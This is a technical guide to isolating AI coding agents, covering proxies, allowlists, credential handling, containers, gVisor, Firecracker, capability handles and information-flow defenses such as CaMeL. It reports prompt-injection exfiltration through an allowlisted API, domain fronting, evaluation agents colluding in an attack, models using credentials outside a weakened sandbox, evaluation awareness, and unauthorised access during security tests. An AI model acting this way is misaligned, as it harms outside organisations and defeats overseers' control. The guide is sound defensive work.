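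The proxy must also check which address a hostname resolves to. A hostname on the allowlist could resolve to the developer's own machine, or to the metadata address from which programs on a cloud server can often obtain credentials. Claude Code and Codex refuse names that resolve to such addresses. However, the address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and advises adding controls at a lower layer if hostile name servers are a concern. Sandlock looks up each host once at the start and keeps that address, so it cannot change later, but this rules out wildcard entries such as `*.example.com`.

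Isolation has to be tested because it can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators, describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A basic test tries an unlisted host, a direct connection that skips the proxy, a local address, and any internal service that several sandboxes share. The agent should run these probes itself, because commands that a developer types into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox and would not test its restrictions.

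### Address, domain name and full request

| Depth | What the check receives | What it requires | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | A numeric address and, say, port 443 | A firewall or kernel rule | Two services at the same address |
| Domain name | The hostname the program asks for | A proxy | Two requests to the same service |
| Full request | Method, path, headers and body | A proxy that decrypts, and a certificate that the agent's programs trust | Two identical requests, only one of which the user wanted |

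Address rules add little overhead, and Landlock's port rules add no delay to individual calls. But large hosting companies put many customers behind one address, so Wang and Zheng consider address lists necessary but insufficient.

With a domain rule, the program names a host and asks the proxy for an encrypted tunnel to it. The proxy checks the name and then forwards bytes it cannot read, so it cannot check whether the request inside the tunnel is for the same host. Anthropic therefore warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts through domain fronting, in which the request inside the tunnel names a different host from the one the proxy checked.

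A decrypting proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the service. Programs would normally reject the proxy as an impostor, so an administrator has to install its certificate in the agent's environment. Tools such as `gh` and `terraform` may still fail their certificate checks in Claude Code's macOS sandbox, and the documented remedies either exempt them from the sandbox or weaken its network isolation. The proxy also handles everyone's passwords and messages in readable form, so a fault in it is more serious than one in a proxy that only forwards traffic.

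Delay is a minor drawback by comparison. Sandlock's supervisor added about 35 microseconds to a round trip in a simple echo test, whereas calls to a model's API take at least a tenth of a second. The test did not involve decryption, which would add some time.

Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting lets it do so, but only to substitute credentials. A team that wants to filter content can replace the proxy with its own. Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts then stop applying to that traffic, so the replacement also has to restrict destinations.

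### Credentials held at the proxy

An agent cannot leak a key that never enters its environment. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, and the proxy swaps in the real value when a request leaves for an approved host. The command still authenticates, but if it writes the credential to a log, only the placeholder appears there.

If the build in the cleanup case had run this way, the last lines of its log would have held a worthless string. Each credential can have its own list of hosts that may receive the real value, and the developer would still need to list the storage service as the only recipient of the storage key. Without such a list, the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to every allowed host, which could include the message to the chat service.

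Anthropic documents several other gaps. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so it protects only those the user names. On macOS it blocks credential files instead of replacing their contents, so tools that need those files stop working. If the user gives a pattern to locate the secret inside a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Amazon's cloud requires a signature computed over each request, which the proxy has to recompute after the swap. It cannot do this for some requests, such as streaming uploads, and those fail.

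Codex's cloud version has a simpler rule. Secrets are available while a setup script installs dependencies, and OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts. This is safer, but it doesn't work for tasks in which the agent itself has to log in to a service.

Keeping a key at the proxy prevents theft but not misuse. If the agent asks to delete a storage bucket, the proxy adds the real key to the request, just as it would for a download. The proxy can become a confused deputy unless it also checks what each request does.

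### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both network and file access because an agent can use a gap in one restriction to get around the other. If network access is unrestricted, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, such as an SSH key. If file access is unrestricted, it could edit the settings and start-up files that the sandbox normally protects, and gain network access the next time they take effect.

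Local sockets involve both file access and network access. The socket that controls Docker, for example, is a file on disk, but a process that can connect to it effectively has access to the whole machine. Anyone who loosens file or network restrictions should therefore check how the change affects the other.

Claude Code's sandbox leaves most of the disk readable by default, so it relies heavily on the list of allowed hosts, which starts empty, to protect data. Adding the chat service for the cleanup task therefore lets the script send out nearly any file on the machine, not only the build log. Denying reads outside the project would reduce this risk considerably without hindering the cleanup task.

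One can also give the two permissions to different processes. Sandlock can run commands as a pipeline in which each stage has its own limits. In the cleanup case, one stage could read the log without network access and pass a summary to another stage that can post to the chat service but cannot read the project. The posting stage could then leak only what it received. However, Sandlock does not restrict what passes through the pipe, as Wang and Zheng point out, so a summary containing the key would still reach the channel.

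### What a list of destinations leaves out

Anthropic learned about this limit from an outside researcher's report on Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork's list of allowed network destinations included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Instructions planted in a workspace file led Claude to upload other workspace files through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, and it had no information about whose account would receive the files.

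Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to a network allowlist gives an agent access to every function the domain offers. For an API that accepts uploads, this includes uploading to strangers' accounts. For a code host, it may include publishing or deleting a private repository.

Many lists are much broader than Cowork's was. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset of about 70 domains for downloading common dependencies, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Outsiders can open accounts at all three companies and receive data there. Anthropic's documentation also names `github.com` as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. OpenAI keeps internet access off by default in Codex's cloud version and advises users to allow only the domains and HTTP methods they need. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, tells customers to allow the exact storage host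 its agents use, because a wildcard would let a hijacked agent reach every storage bucket in that Amazon region.

Such entries are tempting because a strict list interrupts work. GitHub makes these interruptions easier to fix for users of its Copilot agent by reporting each blocked address in the pull request, along with the command that made the request. The developer can then add one host instead of guessing at a broad pattern.

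In the cleanup task, even a list that allowed only the chat service would let through both the summary containing the storage key and a request to delete the channel.

### Rules by domain, path, account and data

A practitioner can write narrower rules, most of which require decryption. The examples below assume that the script posts through the chat service's API.

| Rule by | Example for the cleanup task | What it adds | What still gets through |
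|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Only the chat service | Blocks every other service | Deleting a channel; posting the key |
| Method and path | Only `POST` to the path for new messages | Blocks deletion through other paths | A message to an outsider's account; posting the key |
| Account | Only with the team's own token | Blocks messages to outsiders' accounts | Posting the key in the team's channel |
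| Data carried | No message containing a known secret | Blocks the summary with the key | Private information that the check does not recognise |

Every web request has a method, such as `GET` to fetch something or `POST` to submit something. Codex's cloud version can restrict an agent to `GET` and two other methods that normally change nothing. The agent could then download files, but the cleanup script could not post its summary. Sandlock's rules can combine method, host and path, so a developer could allow requests that post new messages and refuse all others. Path rules work less well with services that accept every operation at one path and read the operation from the request body.

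Even a read-only rule does not prevent leaks, because a web address can contain private data and the receiving site will usually log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that lists of trusted sites are inadequate, partly because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. ChatGPT therefore loads a page automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user receives a warning. OpenAI acknowledges that this check does not establish whether the page is trustworthy. It also cannot help with the cleanup summary, which is sent in the body of an API request.

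Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak by filtering requests by account. A decrypting proxy now passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Cowork requests are indistinguishable from other customers' requests once they reach Anthropic's servers. This places the proxy closer to the agent's code than the general procedure recommends, so it probably offers less protection if that code gains control of the whole virtual machine.

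The two versions of the cleanup summary have the same domain, path and account, so only a rule about data can separate them. OpenAI describes its link safeguard as a way to detect when information from a conversation would reach a third party. The user may then see that information and decide whether to proceed. For the storage key, an exact search would be enough, since a proxy that already holds the key can block any outgoing message that contains it. The search would miss a key in a different encoding, as well as a customer's name or an unreleased product in the same log. To catch those, a check would need to track where the data came from or hold the message until somebody has read it.

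## Evidence from container security on how strongly to isolate

The kernel enforces most of the file and network limits described so far, and it also carries out the system calls of the code it is limiting. If that code exploits a flaw in the kernel, the limits stop working. A developer can reduce this risk by running the agent's code on a separate kernel from the rest of the machine. Cloud companies have long faced the same problem because they run strangers' programs side by side, so researchers have already measured how well some of the options resist attack and how much they slow programs down.

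### Which kernel the agent's code reaches

An ordinary process makes its system calls to the host machine's kernel with all the user's permissions. An attacker who controlled `cleanup.py` could therefore read the developer's SSH keys without having to bypass any protection.

A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, fewer privileges and, if the developer sets them, limits on memory and processor time. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. The processes appear to have a machine to themselves, but they still use the host's kernel. To escape the container, an attacker needs a flaw in a part of the kernel that the container can call, a flaw in the software that sets up the container, or a configuration mistake.

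Google's gVisor places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the container and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, while a separate helper opens files for it. To escape, an attacker would first have to take over the Sentry through a flaw in its code, and then break out of the Sentry's process, which can make only a few types of system call to the host.

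Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over this guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, they need a flaw in the processor, in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, or in the Firecracker program, which imitates a disk and a network card. Firecracker runs with few privileges, so an attacker who took it over would still have to break out of a restricted process.

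In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted the types of system call that can reach the host under each isolation option.

| Option | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Types of call that can reach the host, of about 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The host's | All |
| Default Docker container | The host's | All but 44 |
| gVisor | The Sentry | 53, or 68 if it uses the host's networking |
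| Firecracker | A guest Linux kernel | 36 |

### Why a filter leaves the kernel exposed

Docker blocks those 44 calls mainly with a seccomp filter. A permitted call still runs the same kernel code as it would without the filter. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's guide to the options, points out that a program can therefore still exploit a flaw in the kernel's handling of `write`. A filter could block `write` too, but then hardly any program would work.

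A filter is therefore most useful against flaws in parts of the kernel that ordinary programs seldom need. In gVisor, the Sentry runs the script's `write` in its own code and determines what, if anything, to request from the host. gVisor and Firecracker also use seccomp filters, but on their own processes. These filters can be much stricter because each process needs only a few dozen types of system call.

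WebAssembly programs make no system calls and can call only the functions that the host explicitly provides. WebAssembly suits small, self-contained programs, but according to shayon.dev it isn't ready for arbitrary code in arbitrary languages, which is what a coding agent writes.

### Known exploits against default containers

*A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) tested containers with real exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The researchers collected 400 recent Linux exploits from a public database and kept 223 that might affect a container. They then removed near-duplicates and exploits that failed even on ordinary Linux, which left 88. They ran each of these on ordinary Linux and in a container with Docker's default settings.

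| What the exploit achieves | Worked on ordinary Linux | Worked with a default container |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Leak of sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Crash or exhaustion of resources | 15 | 11 |
| Administrator rights | 37 | 4 |
| All (one exploit counts twice above) | 88 | 50 |

The total of 50 out of 88 (57%) is not an escape rate, because it includes attacks on programs inside the container. For flaws in web applications, servers and libraries, the researchers ran the vulnerable program in a container and attacked it from outside. Most of these attacks succeeded, because a container does little to protect the programs inside it. An agent in a container is likewise still open to prompt injection.

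The last category is more relevant to escapes, because a process with full administrator rights on the host can switch off the container's restrictions. Only four of 37 such exploits worked by default. Another seven would have worked if the container had the privilege to administer the network, bringing the total to 11 (30%). Configuring a firewall from inside the container requires this privilege, so setting one up there to restrain the agent can expose more of the kernel. A proxy outside the container avoids this.

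Linux divides the administrator's power into 38 privileges, and Docker gave its containers 14 of them. This restriction, together with the call filter and Linux's additional access rules, blocked 32 of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and resource limits blocked eight, most of which the other mechanisms also blocked. So the separation that makes a container look like its own machine contributed much less than the removal of privileges.

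The mechanisms also depend on one another. Lin and colleagues found exploits that were blocked only when both the namespaces and the privileges were configured properly. Docker did not limit memory or processor time by default, and setting these limits blocked five more of the attacks that exhaust resources. The same limits would stop an agent's runaway build from freezing the machine, so they are worth setting even if nobody expects an attack.

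The exploits date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers deliberately installed kernels with the matching flaws. The results therefore show which restrictions help when a flaw exists, but not how often an up-to-date machine has one. Testing a fixed list of exploits also provides little evidence about attackers who can find new flaws. This limitation matters more for agents than it used to, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

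### The runc flaws of November 2025

Docker normally creates containers with a program called runc. In November 2025, one of runc's developers disclosed three serious flaws in it, each of which could lead to a complete breakout from the container. All three bypassed runc's restrictions on writing to certain special files, some of which control the kernel (Sarai, 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*).

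The flaws were in runc, and the kernel worked as designed. But containers share the host's kernel, so changing certain kernel settings from inside one container can affect the whole machine. Inside a virtual machine, the same breakout would reach only the guest kernel's settings, and the attacker would still have to escape the virtual machine.

The attacker also needed some control over the container's configuration, because all three attacks relied on custom mounts, which determine what files appear where in the container. Sarai writes that people who don't run container images from unknown sources were not exposed. But he adds that a Dockerfile, the text file of instructions for building an image, can also specify such mounts. Coding agents often write Dockerfiles, so a team that lets an agent build images should treat those builds as untrusted, even if it never downloads an image from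 an unknown source.

Two of the attacks fail if the container's processes don't run as root (the administrator account), or if root inside the container corresponds to an ordinary account outside. Against the third, Sarai recommends running runc without administrator rights, which blocks most of the dangerous writes. AppArmor and SELinux, two systems that add access rules to Linux, could not stop the full version of the third attack. That attack could also disable their rules for a container, removing the protection they gave against the other two flaws.

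The runc alternatives crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws, so switching programs would not necessarily have helped. A third alternative is LXC, whose developers regard any container as fundamentally insecure if its root account is also root on the host, so they do not count escapes from such containers as security bugs.

Flaws of this kind have appeared before. *Towards Improving Container Security* examined 59 vulnerabilities in 11 container programs and found nine public escape exploits, covering five of the programs. In all nine, some component of the host had leaked into the container. shayon.dev describes another such leak in runc from January 2024. Anyone who relies on containers has to keep both the kernel and the container software up to date, even if their policy file is correct.

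### How much host-kernel code still runs

Anjali and colleagues tested whether gVisor and Firecracker use much less of the host's kernel than a container does. They recorded which lines of kernel code ran during four simple ten-minute workloads: calculation, network traffic, memory allocation and file writing.

| Option | Lines of host-kernel code that ran at least once | Share of the kernel's 806,318 lines |
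|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% |

gVisor used slightly more of the kernel than a container, and both gVisor and Firecracker used more than an ordinary process. Part of the explanation is that virtual machines need kernel code of their own, which gVisor also used in this test. The Sentry also repeats work that the host's kernel still does. It has its own network software, for example, but the host checks and forwards the packets as well.

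This result does not mean that gVisor is as easy to escape as a container. The workloads were harmless, so the count reflects only normal use. A hostile program in a container could call many parts of the kernel that these tests never used, and could choose the arguments of each call. In gVisor it would have to act through the Sentry, which makes fewer types of call, and some of them much less often. In the memory test, the kernel's main function for mapping memory ran more than a million times for the container, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. Anjali and colleagues call such measurements only a hint about security. The study does undermine the simpler claim that a second kernel keeps a program's work out of the host kernel.

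### How much isolation slows programs down

How strongly a program is isolated makes almost no difference to its speed if it only computes, since such programs seldom call the kernel. Isolation has a larger effect on programs that use files or networks. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with ordinary Docker containers on the same machine.

| Operation | Docker container | gVisor |
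|---|---|---|
| Creating and removing a container | 1.01 s | 1.12 s |
| A very simple system call | 0.29 µs | 0.63 µs |
| Opening and closing a file in gVisor's own temporary storage | 2.4 µs | 28.4 µs |
| Opening and closing a file on the host | 2.4 µs | 518 µs |

Opening a file on the host took 216 times as long in gVisor, because the request has to pass through the helper process. Each open still took only 518 microseconds, about half a thousandth of a second. If `cleanup.py` deleted 500 files and each deletion took that long, the delay would be about a quarter of a second. A large build that opens hundreds of thousands of files could take minutes longer. Importing common Python libraries from the host usually took two to four times as long, and large downloads ran at about a third of the normal speed.

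These figures are old, and gVisor has changed since. Anjali and colleagues found that its network speed had risen by nearly 800% within about a year, though it was still the slowest option they compared. In 2023, gVisor also changed its default method of intercepting system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes overhead from unfinished optimisation, which should shrink, from structural overhead, such as the extra software that every call must pass through.

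gVisor's *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021), an account of its use at the Chinese company Ant, also concludes that the cost of interception can be reduced but not eliminated. How much it matters depends on how often a program calls the kernel, and most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second. By the 2019 figures, 200,000 of the simplest calls would take about 0.07 seconds longer in gVisor than in a container. Calls that need the helper process would take far longer.

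In the 2020 tests, Firecracker's network throughput matched the host's, but a message took 371 microseconds to go to another machine and back, compared with 149 for a container and 319 for gVisor. That delay is tiny compared with the time an agent waits for its model. Northflank, a hosting vendor, estimates that small virtual machines start in roughly 125 to 300 milliseconds and use less than 5 to 10 MiB of additional memory. The start-up estimate may not include the time to install the tools an agent needs. Developers can avoid much of that time by preparing a virtual machine once, saving its complete state and starting copies from that saved state.

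### How often models leave a weakened sandbox

A boundary also matters less if the agent rarely tries to cross it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic tested this in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

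The drop from 39% is large, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably too small to mean much. The test measures how often a model uses an existing opening, not whether it could break out of a sound container or virtual machine. Models that get better at finding bugs could become more able to break out, even as they use existing openings less often.

A rate of 3.1% would also add up over many tasks. If an agent met 100 such openings and each outcome were independent, the probability of it taking at least one would be $1 - 0.969^{100}$, or about 96%. Everyday work presumably offers fewer openings than a test designed to provide them, but a team still shouldn't leave a known gap in place just because the model usually ignores it.

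The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a related result from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge rated Mythos 5.2 as internally treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These transcripts may not be from the sandbox test. As cheema argues, Anthropic has not estimated how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so nobody can correct the 3.1% for it.

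### Choosing a level of isolation

How strongly to isolate an agent depends mainly on what else an attacker could reach by taking over the host's kernel. On a laptop with one user, the most valuable data often belongs to the account that runs the agent, so well-chosen file and network rules protect more than a second kernel would. On a server shared by a hundred customers, one kernel flaw could expose all of them.

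| Situation | Reasonable choice | Start-up and overhead |
|---|---|---|
| One developer supervises an agent on their own project | A process sandbox, using for example bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt | A few milliseconds per command |
| One team runs agents unattended, with packages from public sources | A container without root, on a machine that holds little else | About a second to create and remove; little slowdown afterwards |
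| Several customers share a host, and the code mostly computes | gVisor | Slightly longer to create than a container; slow file access |
| Several customers share a host, and the code uses many files or needs root | A small virtual machine for each customer | Roughly 125 to 300 ms to boot; slower network round trips |
| An agent searches for security flaws or runs suspected malware | A virtual machine on a separate computer with no valuable data | The same, plus the cost of the computer |

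The start-up times come from different tests and are not directly comparable. The container time includes Docker's preparation and the removal of the container, while the virtual machine time covers only the boot.

Teams can also combine containers and virtual machines. According to Anjali and colleagues, Amazon once ran its customers' short programs in containers, with a separate virtual machine for each customer. A kernel flaw could then expose a customer's programs to one another, but not to a different customer. An organisation could similarly give each customer or project its own virtual machine and run each agent task in a new container.

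Combining layers can also weaken them. Developers who want a sandbox inside a container sometimes start the container in Docker's privileged mode, which removes the system-call filter, the limits on privileges and the separation from the host's devices. According to shayon.dev, the result is arguably weaker than a plain container. Claude Code's shell sandbox similarly needs a weaker setting to run inside an unprivileged container. Developers often make such compromises because an agent has to build its own containers, and a virtual machine often suits these agents better. Anthropic mentions Docker Sandboxes, which gives each agent a virtual machine with its own Docker service, so the agent doesn't need access to the host's.

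### What stronger isolation leaves unsolved

If `cleanup.py` ran in Firecracker with write access to a project folder shared from the host and access to the chat service, it would still delete the datasets from that folder and post the storage key. The virtual machine would protect the rest of the host, which the script would not have harmed anyway. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after an unattended run.

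Wrong settings can also undo a strong boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A separate kernel does not prevent this, because the traffic leaves through a connection the host permits.

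Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor from the host. When the script runs in a container, a kernel hook on the host can record each `unlinkat` call and the path of each deleted file. In a Firecracker virtual machine, the guest kernel handles those calls, and the host kernel receives only Firecracker's reads and writes to a virtual disk. A team that wants the detailed record has to run the monitor inside the virtual machine, where code that takes over the guest kernel can disable the monitor.

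## Granting narrow authority instead of filtering requests

When `cleanup.py` tries to delete a file, most of the controls described so far compare the request with a rule. The script can name any file on the machine, so the rule has to be correct for all of them. A developer can instead start the script with no access and grant it only what the task needs. No rule is then needed to protect the datasets, because the script has no usable way to refer to them.

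### From capability lists to Capsicum

The idea goes back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966), which described how one computer could safely run several people's programs. The supervisor, which corresponds to today's kernel, keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each capability points to one object, such as an area of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to anything that isn't listed, and only the supervisor can add entries. In security, "capability" has since come to mean an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use.

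In most operating systems, a program instead names a file by its path, and the system separately checks whether the program's account may use it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could have the compiler write debugging output to a file of their choice. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so it had permission to write any file there. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* recounts that a user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

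Every permission check in this story returned the correct result. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX, but it had no way to specify that it was opening this particular file for the user and should have only the user's rights. GNU's *confused deputy* attributes the problem to the separation of designation (specifying which thing one means) from authorization. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, proposes that a launcher with limited authority open the debugging file and pass the open file to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's rights, it cannot open the billing file or pass it to the compiler.

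An agent that follows a planted instruction is in the same position as the compiler. An outsider with no access to the team's chat writes the message, and the agent sends it with the developer's token.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued against the common beliefs that capabilities are equivalent to access control lists, cannot be confined and cannot be revoked. Both capabilities and access control lists record who may do what to which object, and they can hold the same permissions. But as Hardy's compiler shows, only a capability ties a request to the permission that the requester meant to use. A holder can pass a capability on only to someone it already has a capability to reach, which makes confinement possible. To make access revocable, an owner can hand out access to a small intermediary that forwards requests, and switch the intermediary off later.

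Gutmann (2015) criticized the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* in a mailing-list post of the same name. He objected that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice.

Capsicum answers the second complaint fairly well. Robert Watson and colleagues presented it in 2010 as an addition to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Unix file descriptors, the small numbers a process uses to refer to files it has opened, were already close to capabilities. The kernel keeps the table of open files, so a process cannot invent a working descriptor. Capsicum lets a program restrict what a descriptor permits, for example to reading. It also adds a capability mode, which a process can enter but never leave. In this mode the kernel does not let the process open files by their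 full path, and the process can work only through descriptors it already holds or later receives.

### A handle to the build cache

For the cleanup task, a launcher on FreeBSD could do the following:

1. Open `/home/dev/app/build/cache` and restrict the descriptor to listing files, reading their dates and deleting them.
2. Open the script and Python's own libraries for reading only.
3. Enter capability mode and run the script with these descriptors and no others.

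Suppose the cache directory has descriptor 3. The script deletes a file with a call such as `unlinkat(3, "old.o", 0)`, which names the file relative to that directory. The kernel rejects full paths and relative paths that lead outside the directory. If the script tries to use the wrong path from the settings file, the call fails.

Let $H$ be the set of handles that a script holds, and $E(h)$ the set of effects that handle $h$ permits. Then for every script $s$,

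$$\text{effects}(s) \subseteq \bigcup_{h \in H} E(h)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s$, so the wording no longer matters for files outside the cache. Barring a flaw in the kernel, the datasets survive whether the agent made a mistake, obfuscated the script or followed planted instructions.

The `bwrap` policy also protected the datasets, and for a single script the two approaches differ little. Handles are more useful when a program acts for several parties, because a sandbox rule gives the process the same combined permissions whichever party it is acting for, while a handle from the caller carries only the caller's authority.

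The agent's original script would fail in capability mode because it opens files by full path. This restriction was an obstacle when people had to adapt old programs, but an agent writes new scripts all the time and can use the handle from the start. Linux doesn't have Capsicum, but Landlock gives a similar result for files.

The bound is tight only if the handles are narrow. If a handle $h$ leads to another program, $E(h)$ includes whatever that program will do on request. A connection to the chat service is such a handle, so a script that holds both it and the build log can still post the storage key to the chat.

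### Scoped tokens and coarse services

For outside services, the closest equivalent of a handle is a scoped token, a credential that permits only certain operations on certain things. The cleanup script's chat token may well have worked in every channel. Slack's incoming webhooks are much narrower. Each is a secret web address that lets its holder post to one channel, but not read messages or delete anything. GitHub offers tokens limited to selected repositories and kinds of operation, and Amazon's storage service can sign a web address that permits one operation on one file for a limited time.

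Many services don't offer permissions this narrow. Their smallest permission may cover a whole mailbox or every project in an account, so an agent that needs one message gets access to all of them. A developer can then keep the broad token in a small separate program that offers the agent a single operation, such as "post to the builds channel". This moves the problem to the small program, which is now a deputy and has to check its inputs properly. But the program is a few dozen lines long and somebody can review it, which is better than giving the agent the full token.

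No token scope prevents the cleanup leak, because the problem was in the text. A check must track where the text came from to address this.

### Labels that also go by the name of capabilities

Debenedetti and colleagues published the CaMeL design (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") with Google DeepMind in 2025. Its capabilities are mostly different from Hardy's. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are labels on data. Each value is labelled with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it).

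Unlike a file handle, which lets its holder do something, a label grants no authority. A policy checks the label when a tool call is about to use the value. A system with labels therefore still checks whether each request is allowed, but it can use provenance that the controls on text and network traffic mostly lacked.

When a program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as follows, with $S$ for sources and $R$ for readers:

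$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y) \qquad\qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both.

### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with one language model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. A task goes through these steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run.
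2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model doesn't see the results.
3. Where the plan needs somebody to understand a text, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer comes back as a value in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value and carries them over to whatever it computes from that value.
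5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the cleanup task, the plan could look like this:

```
for f in list_cache(older_than_days=30):
    delete_from_cache(f)
log = read_file("build.log")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this build log", log)
post_message(channel="builds", text=summary)
```

Suppose the log contains an instruction, printed by a package, to delete the repository. Only the quarantined model reads the log, and it cannot delete anything. At worst it returns a strange summary. The plan was complete before the model read the log, so the injected instruction cannot add a step to it.

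The interpreter uses labels to keep the storage key private. The log's label lists only the developer as a reader, and `summary` inherits this label. The policy for `post_message` requires everyone in the channel to be among the text's readers. The rest of the team isn't listed, so the interpreter refuses the call. Like Tether, it would also refuse a summary that left out the key. The developer would then have to approve the message or ask for less.

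The labels also address a weakness that the two-model pattern has on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. Anyone who can write in the channel may be able to influence which address the model extracts. The message could then go to a stranger even though the plan's steps stay as the user intended. With labels, the address is marked as coming from the channel, and a policy that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the call.

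### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses similar labels without a complete plan in advance. Its model picks one tool call at a time, as ordinary agents do, and the conversation so far also has a label. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the data.

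If the model needs the content, it can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label and the policy will block some later actions. The model can instead ask a quarantined model a question and fix the type of the answer. FIDES records this type in the label, because a yes or no carries at most one bit and leaves an attacker little room for instructions. In the cleanup case, the agent could ask whether the build succeeded, and a policy could permit posting that one bit even though it comes from a private log. Costa and colleagues left this typed output out of their experiments, so its practical value is untested.

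*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the user's request and write rules about tool names and arguments. For the cleanup, these might allow deletion only under `build/cache` and messages only to the builds channel. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and it doesn't label data. Its rules are closer to the permission rules in Claude Code than to Hardy's handles, but they are written for a single task.

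The rules may need to change when the agent learns something new. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, checks this condition. Any update that would allow something new needs approval. A hostile web page may lead the model to propose a looser policy, but that policy cannot take effect unnoticed. Progent would not catch the key in the summary, though, because the tool and the channel are both correct.

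### Results on AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks and a set of planted instructions. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The last result is partly due to the set-up, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark plants its attacks, and a real deployment has no list of such fields.

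The completed tasks are more informative. These are the rates without any attack:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
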